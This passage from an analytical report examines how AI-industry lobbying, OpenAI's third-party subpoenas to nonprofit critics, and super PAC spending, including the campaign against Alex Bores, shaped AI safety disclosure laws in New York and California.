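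Larger companies lobbied too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The spending shows that they cared about such bills, but not what they asked for. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported Bores's claim that Andreessen Horowitz was calling New York's members of Congress to get them to speak against the bill.

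The advertisements greatly overstated the bill's likely effects. The AI Alliance said the bill would slow a technology sector "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs", but that figure counts all the sector's jobs, not just those at risk. The American Innovators Network said hundreds of thousands of jobs were at risk, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. The AI Alliance's campaign page called the bill far more onerous than any established framework in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the European Union's AI Act, whose binding duties also cover smaller models.

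The AI Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, as well as technology companies. Field asked several of them whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern University replied, and it had not commented by publication. A university could belong to the Alliance without approving the campaign or knowing about it, although the article's headline says that universities were "part of the push" against the bill. Their membership still let the Alliance present itself as more than an industry group while it ran the ads.

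The bill's supporters also campaigned. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. Polls put support among New Yorkers at 84%. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, also helped her raise money. Dayen's sources suspected that the governor delayed her decision on the bill to collect donations from both sides. Her spokeswoman told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

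### Whether lobbying caused the changes in New York

The order of events suggests that lobbying helped weaken the New York bill. Opponents failed to stop it in June, and by November NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing Hochul to reject it. In December she proposed a much weaker text. Gounardes, who took part in the negotiations, said "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the act to look more like California's law, and Hochul proposed that change.

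Still, the outcome doesn't closely match what the opponents requested. The groups that asked Hochul to reject the bill didn't get a veto. Lapowsky's two sources said the governor's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought. They said the group had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, but Hochul's draft removed that wording too. Tech:NYC declined to comment. Both sources disliked the proposal and so had some reason to make it look extreme, though this would be an odd detail to invent.

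If they were right, pressure from Tech:NYC can't explain the whole rewrite. Other lobbyists may have asked for more. One source guessed, as a "gut reaction," that Hochul was frightened by Leading the Future, which began its advertisements against Bores that same week. Or perhaps nobody asked for so much, and her staff found it easier to copy a law another state had already passed than to negotiate each clause.

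In her signing memo, Hochul explained the changes by saying that the bill was not specific enough. This is plausible, because California's text gives more detail about what a company's framework must cover. But it doesn't explain the cut in fines, since a $10 million penalty is as specific as a $1 million one. The memo also doesn't rule out that she gave way to lobbyists, because an official who had done so would probably still offer a respectable reason.

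Federal politics may also have influenced the rewrite. Trump had said that week that he would sign an order against state AI laws, and he signed it two days after Hochul's office sent the rewrite. If Hochul expected a federal challenge, she might have felt safer with the same law as California. There is no direct evidence that this was her motive, but it would also explain why the rewrite matched California's law.

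Comparing the drafts can't show which of these explanations is right, because Hochul replaced the whole bill at once. For example, the new version dropped a clause on distilled models that the American Innovators Network had complained about. But SB 53 has no such clause, so it would have been dropped even if the group had never mentioned it.

New York's amended law limits reports of stolen model weights in the same words that California's legislators had adopted to address opposition concerns. Opponents in Sacramento therefore probably helped to weaken New York's law too, regardless of what anyone said to Hochul. Newsom boasted in January 2026 that New York had "adopted our approach", which included this concession to the opposition.

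Lobbying almost certainly weakened SB 53, since the legislature said so in its own analysis. It probably helped weaken New York's act too, but it is unclear whether Hochul would have signed a stronger one without it. Her office's drafts and its correspondence with lobbyists from that autumn would be much better evidence than the spending totals. They might show that a trade group supplied the wording, or that her lawyers had settled on California's text before the advertisements began.

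## OpenAI's subpoenas to supporters of disclosure

In August 2025, while the California Assembly was still considering SB 53, OpenAI sent third-party subpoenas to Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. It demanded documents, including everything they had on SB 53. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk over OpenAI's plan to restructure. At least six other nonprofits received subpoenas in the same case. OpenAI called the subpoenas routine, but several recipients accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

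### How a third-party subpoena works

During discovery in a federal civil case, either side can subpoena evidence from people outside the case. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer can sign and issue the subpoena without having a judge review it first.

The documents must be relevant to a party's claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Relevance is easy to show, since a document doesn't have to prove anything by itself. If a company claims that a rival secretly paid campaigners to attack it, a record of the rival's payment to a campaign group would be relevant, but the group's emails to a legislator about the wording of a bill generally would not be, unless something connected the rival to them.

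A recipient usually has 14 days to send a written objection to the lawyer who issued the subpoena. The recipient can then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order for them. The recipient can also ask a court to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. These disputes normally start in a court near the recipient, so a subpoena from a California case can come before a judge in Oklahoma.

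Answering a subpoena in full can be expensive, even for someone with nothing to hide. In a hypothetical case, if a search finds 4,000 messages that might qualify and a lawyer who charges $400 an hour can review 50 of them an hour, the review takes 80 hours and costs $32,000. A small nonprofit could easily have that many messages about its main campaign. Under the rules, lawyers are supposed to avoid imposing undue expense on people outside the lawsuit, but those people may need a lawyer to use that protection.

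### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left after a power struggle, and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of breaching the founding agreement by putting commercial gain ahead of the public good (Metz and Rocha, *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*).

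Encode filed an amicus brief (advice to the court from someone outside the case) that supported some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, filed an opposition to Encode's brief, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, submitted a brief of her own, according to a list of court papers published by Law360. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

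By then Musk had also made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Its board unanimously rejected the offer, which the company called a "sham bid" designed to impede its fundraising, according to Fortune (2025). On 9 April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims alleging that Musk had used lawsuits, social media and press statements to sabotage the company for xAI's benefit. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 12 August that Musk had to face the harassment claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025).

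The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask outsiders whether Musk had paid for or organised attacks on it. It had fewer other grounds for asking, because an order that summer stopped it from arguing that Musk's "unclean hands" barred his claims, a defence that could have made more of his conduct relevant. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* covers the order.

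### Who received the subpoenas

OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later replied that the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often deliver legal papers part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

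The visit is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because Rule 45 requires someone to deliver a subpoena to the person it names. OpenAI's decision to subpoena Calvin as well as his employer mattered more, because his subpoena could cover messages on his own phone and accounts.

On 19 August a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston was in California at the time and received two 15-page subpoenas by email. One was for him and the other was for The Midas Project, which he founded and where he was the only employee. The group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business and organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, about the restructuring.

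By mid-October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Besides Encode and The Midas Project, Field names the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in August and the institute itself on 2 October.

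The San Francisco Standard reported on Calvin's subpoena in September. He gave his full account on X on 10 October, after Newsom signed SB 53. He told Goldman that he had waited because he didn't want the debate over the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting (*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, 2025).

### What OpenAI asked Encode for

Kwon responded the same day and published an excerpt from the subpoena listing all nine requests, so that people could "judge for themselves". The blogger thezvi transcribed the excerpt in *OpenAI #15*. The table summarises the requests.

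| Request | Documents that OpenAI wanted | Does the wording require a link to Musk, his bid or his alleged allies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any involvement by Musk in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Any part that Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute played in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
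| 4 | Actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk or his companies | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any involvement by Musk in the open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes, or to some other bid |

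Request 7 sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", "including" any about coordination with Musk over the bill. The request therefore also covered documents that had nothing to do with Musk. If OpenAI had wanted only evidence that Musk was behind Encode's work on SB 53, its lawyers could have requested only the documents about coordination with him.

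Calvin had written that OpenAI wanted all his private communications on SB 53, and the excerpt confirms this. He also said OpenAI had asked for his messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not name those groups in any of its nine requests, although a reader of his thread might think it had singled them out. Calvin was still right about the requests' reach, because they would have covered messages to anyone about SB 53 or OpenAI's structure.

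Kwon's description was less accurate. He said the subpoena was meant to make Encode's funding and its involvement in the case transparent. That fits six of the requests well and partly fits Request 5, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed everything Encode had written about a state bill. In a later post, he said that "all" was standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate and narrow, and that the rest of the text made the real concern clear.

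Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53". This seems to conflict with his statement, in the same post, that the matter was not about SB 53. OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was paying for both efforts, but Kwon's words suggest the company was interested in the bill's backers as well as the lawsuit's.

The subpoena to Johnston, which Kwon also published, asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and for everything it had on OpenAI's governance, structure and potential investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The subpoena did not mention SB 53, but Field reports that OpenAI asked LASST for all communications on two other bills, SB 1047 and AB 501,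 the second of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

### How the recipients responded

Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had explained it was not funded by Musk, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since". Kwon said that the exchanges were civil, and that Calvin's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

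Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything. He said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so if Musk were the donor, Johnston joked, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". Besides its donors' names, the group had to protect former OpenAI employees who had spoken to it confidentially for its report on the company. Full compliance would have exposed them to the company they had criticised.

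Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, called OpenAI's subpoena to the foundation "quite over-broad". She said the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also described the subpoenas to the institute as quite broad.

### What the court did about discovery

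That August, OpenAI had already asked the court to order Meta to comply with a subpoena for documents. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in June, and Meta objected in July, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. OpenAI said that Musk had asked Zuckerberg about helping to finance Musk's takeover bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent.

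Meta told the court that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI, and that its own communications about OpenAI's restructuring were not relevant "even as narrowed", StratNews Global reports. Musk's lawyers said they had already handed over documents about the bid and that the "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the trial. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years", according to Malay Mail (2025).

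The court sided with Musk and Meta for the time being. A magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, ruled that discovery on the bid and any involvement by Meta must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge as saying that same month that the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow such discovery, after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

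Calvin cited a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI, and thezvi wrote that the judge had admonished the company for going so far beyond what it needed. The remark Field quotes shows that a judge thought OpenAI was asking for too much, but it concerned discovery about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI and his past plans for the company. It was not a ruling on whether Encode had to hand over its messages about SB 53.

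OpenAI does not appear to have enforced any of the subpoenas to nonprofits. It never replied to Encode's objection, according to Calvin, and Kwon wrote on 10 October, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Johnston had not produced everything OpenAI asked for either. It is less clear what happened with the other five groups, but some may have voluntarily handed over a few documents.

The trial did not settle whether Musk had worked with any of them. In March 2026, *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time. Metz and Rocha report that in May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had not. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims without the jury considering their merits, and Musk promised to appeal.

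### The case that this was ordinary discovery

Kwon mainly argued that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit. It was among the first outside groups to support Musk's side, and he said it had not fully disclosed its funding. If a rival had secretly paid for Encode's brief, that would have helped OpenAI's harassment claim.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, replied that Encode was not a party to the case, that nonprofits often file such briefs, and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. He added that the brief contained information about funding. Filing a brief probably matters less legally than either man implied, because Rule 45 lets a party subpoena anyone who has relevant documents, whether or not they have filed anything, and a group that has filed can still object to an irrelevant request.

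OpenAI's treatment of Meta is better evidence for Kwon. Meta is far too large for a subpoena to frighten it, and it wasn't sponsoring SB 53, but OpenAI also asked it for documents about "any actual or potential restructuring" of OpenAI. By June 2025 OpenAI had also subpoenaed three of Musk's other companies, Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink. OpenAI's lawyers therefore didn't devise their broad questions about its structure for small nonprofits. Meta's phrase "even as narrowed" also suggests that OpenAI narrowed its request to Meta, as Kwon said lawyers normally do.

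But OpenAI had a specific reason to suspect Meta, because Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about Encode or The Midas Project. Kwon said The Midas Project had been "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered that it was 19 months old (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). That puts its founding around March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued OpenAI in a state court, but the timing alone is very weak evidence that he was behind the group. Johnston has also said that Musk runs xAI so badly that OpenAI looks "saintly in comparison".

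The Future of Life Institute had a better-known connection to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. OpenAI subpoenaed the institute three days after Newsom signed SB 53, so the subpoena can't have been an attempt to stop the bill.

OpenAI kept pursuing its theory of a coordinated campaign long afterwards. *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel's WME in Musk legal drama* (Jones, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI sent a letter, not a subpoena, telling the Hollywood talent agency WME to preserve records, explain its work for Musk, and say whether it was working with Meta or other competitors. This suggests that OpenAI sincerely believed its theory, even if it had little evidence that nonprofits were part of such a campaign.

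### The case that it was pressure on critics

The request for everything on SB 53 is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's explanation. Encode's brief was about the restructuring, and the bill was about safety disclosure. No public evidence connected Musk to Encode's work on the bill, and OpenAI had asked separately about his money and any coordination with him. A full answer would have shown OpenAI which legislators and former employees Encode had spoken to, and perhaps what compromises the sponsors would accept. At the time, OpenAI was asking Newsom for an exemption from the state's rules. Journalists couldn't get records of Senator Wiener's contacts with the industry, but OpenAI was asking for similar records from the bill's supporters.

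A court can limit who sees documents that a company obtains in discovery, so OpenAI's lobbyists might never have read Encode's messages. That limit would have done little to reassure a former employee whose name the company's lawyers had already seen.

The choice of recipients also fits the accusation. Page pointed out that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in Musk's case. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. Page said all four had also criticised Musk in public. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the case, and Page wrote sarcastically that he expected her subpoena was "forthcoming".

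James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' possible funding by Musk was relevant to the case. He thought such broad demands might be appropriate between two huge companies but were oppressive for small nonprofits. He also thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. Neither spoke for a recipient, so their criticism is more persuasive than Calvin's or Page's.

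Even so, the evidence of pressure is weaker for SB 53 than for the restructuring. OpenAI sent the SB 53 request to Encode and Calvin, but it sent requests about its structure to many of the recipients. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were then deciding whether to approve the new structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Johnston suspected OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork during those weeks. OpenAI completed the restructuring later that October. If OpenAI did mean to intimidate anyone, SB 53 was probably not its main concern.

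Lee suggested another explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who are always aggressive and had not supervised them closely. A lawyer told to look for Musk's influence might have listed every subject on which a group had opposed OpenAI. That would also explain the request to LASST about SB 1047, a failed bill that Musk had publicly supported in 2024. But it would not excuse OpenAI, because Kwon defended the requests instead of apologising.

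Some people inside the company were uneasy about the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He largely shared Kwon's view of Musk, who he agreed was "certainly out to get us", but he thought there was enough public material to fight Musk with, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not claim to know why the lawyers had written the requests as they did.

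### The right to private political association

Encode may have had a constitutional objection besides the usual one about relevance. The First Amendment protects the freedom to organise for political purposes, and courts have held that forcing a group to reveal its members or private discussions can interfere with that freedom.

The leading case is *NAACP v. Alabama*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1958. Alabama sued the civil rights organisation and obtained a court order for the names and addresses of its members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP. It noted that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosure would probably discourage people from joining. The Court held that Alabama's reasons for wanting the list did not justify that harm.

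*Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision, applied the principle to discovery between private parties. Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California, wanted internal messages from the campaign that supported it. The court held that a group must first show that disclosure could discourage people from associating or from speaking freely to each other. The side that wants the documents must then meet a much stricter test than ordinary relevance by showing that they are highly relevant to its case, that it has tailored its request carefully, and that it can't get the information another way.

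The court blocked the request in *Perry*, but it protected only private, internal communications about a campaign's strategy and messages.

Under this test, Encode would have had a good objection to Request 7 where it covered messages in which staff planned their campaign for SB 53, because OpenAI would have struggled to show that these were highly relevant to a dispute with Musk. Emails to legislators or their staff are less clearly protected, because those people were outside the campaign, but Encode could still have objected that the emails were irrelevant.

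The demand that Encode identify all its funders raises the same concern as Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership list in the 1950s, though Encode would have had to show that disclosure might scare donors away. Some donors might work in the AI industry and fear for their jobs, but that is a guess, and they would hardly face the dangers that NAACP members did. Request 4 would have helped Encode's case because it asked only about money from Musk and his companies, which shows that OpenAI could have written a narrower request than the one for every donor. thezvi, who attacked most of the subpoena, thought Request 4 was reasonable.

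If Encode had no documents about money from Musk, it could say so and would not need a constitutional defence. The privilege matters when a group has information it wants to keep private. The group has to claim the privilege, so one without a lawyer might hand over messages it had a right to withhold.

No court has applied either case to these subpoenas, because OpenAI did not press for an order against Encode. *NAACP v. Alabama* applies nationwide, but *Perry* binds only some federal courts, including those in California but not those in Oklahoma, where Johnston would normally have fought his subpoena.

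### Motive, and effects that don't depend on it

The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be its instructions to its lawyers and the early drafts of the requests. They might show who added SB 53 and whether the company's lobbyists had asked for it or knew about it. Most of this material is probably confidential between OpenAI and its lawyers, so it may never become public. Comparing all the subpoenas would be easier. If OpenAI demanded every recipient's messages about whatever bill it had worked on, that would suggest a careless template, but the accusation of pressure would be stronger if OpenAI made such demands only of groups with active campaigns.

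OpenAI did not go to court to enforce its requests to Encode, and the reason is unclear. A company that badly needed the documents probably would have, so OpenAI may have cared more about sending the demand than about getting them. But the magistrate judge had just postponed discovery on the bid and Meta, and OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected to lose again.

A subpoena can discourage critics even if nobody intended it to. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and Encode's lawyers spent time on it that another recipient would have had to pay for. The subpoena did not stop SB 53, and Encode kept working on the bill.

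Johnston said that when he tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project after the subpoena, every insurer he approached refused. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage of the dispute, some of which came from Johnston's own decision to speak out. But Johnston would have had nothing to publicise without the subpoena, and staying quiet to remain insurable would also have been a burden. An uninsured group with one employee has to think harder before it publishes something that a large company might sue over. The Midas Project still continued to criticise OpenAI, and in 2026 it accused the company of breaking its own safety framework.

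The subpoenas may have worried organisations that never received one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists them among the things about OpenAI and its foundation that have unsettled leaders of nonprofits and foundations. It would be hard to measure how many of those leaders then decided not to criticise the company, since an organisation that stays silent for fear of a subpoena is unlikely to give that reason publicly.

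## Election spending and the companies' later calls for regulation

AI companies, their executives and their investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, combined company and personal donations. It also counted Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, together with investors who fund the other side, so the total doesn't show how much anyone spent against disclosure laws.

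Much of the money went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but some nonprofits can spend on politics without naming theirs. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public sees the nonprofit's name but not the names of its donors.

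### Who funds Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, shows receipts of $50.3 million up to 31 December.

Nearly all of this came from two sources. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million in August. The filing lists the firm as the donor and credits the money equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, though the news site NOTUS described their shares as personal gifts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September.

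Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). That brought the group's total receipts to $75.5 million by 31 March. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had paid out $24.4 million by then, including $20 million to its two affiliates. Think Big spends on Democrats, and American Mission spends on Republicans. Adding the parent group's payments to the affiliates' spending would count the same dollars twice.

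The Brockmans had also promised a second $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that they backed out.

They also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, which has no special focus on AI. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging — And They’re Swamping Democrats* lists the two gifts separately. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, give a single figure of $50 million, which equals their sum. Before these gifts, Greg Brockman's largest federal donation was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He wrote on New Year's Eve that the government must work closely with the people who build AI if the country is to develop it responsibly and stay competitive.

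Meta concentrated on the states. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta announced $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another group, the American Technology Excellence Project. These are planned amounts, so they don't show what either group received or spent. They are still relevant because every disclosure law passed by then was a state law.

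### Public First Action and its undisclosed donors

Public First Action is a nonprofit that funds three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, run the network, which they set up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026 and had given at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters.

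Carson objects to descriptions of the network as Anthropic's tool. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first $20 million arrived (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi 2026: *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | The firm's | Received in August 2025 |
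| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Reported under their names | Received by March 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal | Received in September 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal | Pledged, then reportedly withdrawn |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Personal | Received in 2025 |
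| Meta | Two state-level groups | $65 million | The company's | Announced |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | The company's | Given by October 2026 |

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it doesn't name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in the spring of 2026 that at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors had passed through the nonprofit to its super PACs. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, and it had ruled out using its first $20 million to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from someone else.

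Six people had given to the super PACs directly, which made their names public. The largest donor of the six, the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that hiding other donors behind a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that wants AI companies to go beyond their own standard practice.

Anthropic's restriction probably limits the network less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for polling and public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. It is unclear whether Anthropic put the same condition on its later gifts.

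Leading the Future names its donors, but it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't. Leading the Future's filing includes $100,000 from a company called Perplex AI. Transformer describes Perplex AI as technically separate from the AI search company Perplexity, which can't legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor.

### Federal lobbying

Companies also spent record amounts on lobbying in Washington. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, used federal filings to add up spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. It found that the three spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

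*OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026), which relays a report from The Verge, gives lower figures for the same quarter: $2.2 million for Nvidia, $2.1 million for Anthropic and $1.5 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.8 million. The reason for the difference is unclear. Neither total includes Meta, which spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

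Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbying subjects included AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, copyright and antitrust. Companies report one total for all their subjects, so these figures don't show how much they spent on disclosure laws.

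### The campaign against Alex Bores

The election most closely tied to a disclosure law was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of several candidates for the open seat. Bores said Leading the Future's backers had pledged $10 million to stop him. The group spent more than $8 million, and as of the primary he was the only candidate it had opposed.

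Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE Act but by then accepted the version that Hochul signed, according to Brown and colleagues. It still called Bores's views extreme, and said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to lead.

Its advertisements had little to do with any of this. Think Big's mailings and text messages attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores told a reporter that the claims were false because he had left Palantir over its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded Palantir. Other advertisements attacked the money Bores was getting from rival political groups.

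The choice of subject was deliberate. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a method that Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, used successfully in 2024, when it campaigned on whatever issues would move voters and didn't mention its own industry. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake. A vote against Bores after such a campaign is very weak evidence of what voters thought about safety disclosure.

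The attack also brought him help. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million on his behalf, according to Transformer:

| Group | Main backers | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action's network | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | $2.5 million |

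Employees of AI companies gave Bores's campaign another $450,000 directly. Leading the Future then argued that Bores was the candidate a company had bought, and several of his opponents repeated the charge.

Bores lost 35% to 39%, with most votes counted. The winner, Micah Lasher, had once been Hochul's policy director, and both she and the district's retiring congressman endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made about $18 million spent for Lasher or against Bores, close to what outside groups spent for Bores. Any effects of the two sides' spending may have largely cancelled out.

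The forecasts are also inconclusive. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose from 61% to 68% over the same period. Bores could have gained from the publicity the attacks brought him, his supporters' money, or rivals falling behind.

The industry didn't gain an obvious ally either, since Lasher had supported the RAISE Act. Carson said before the vote that "we win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

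Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other legislators than about this seat. Fairshake had spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, and Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that members of both parties were afraid of a repeat. A state legislator considering a disclosure bill in 2027 could learn from Bores's case that sponsoring one might bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also $19 million in support.

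### What the November results can show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and several politicians and campaigners called the result a rejection of the AI industry. Bores said that allying with the industry's worst parts was "just kryptonite for a campaign".

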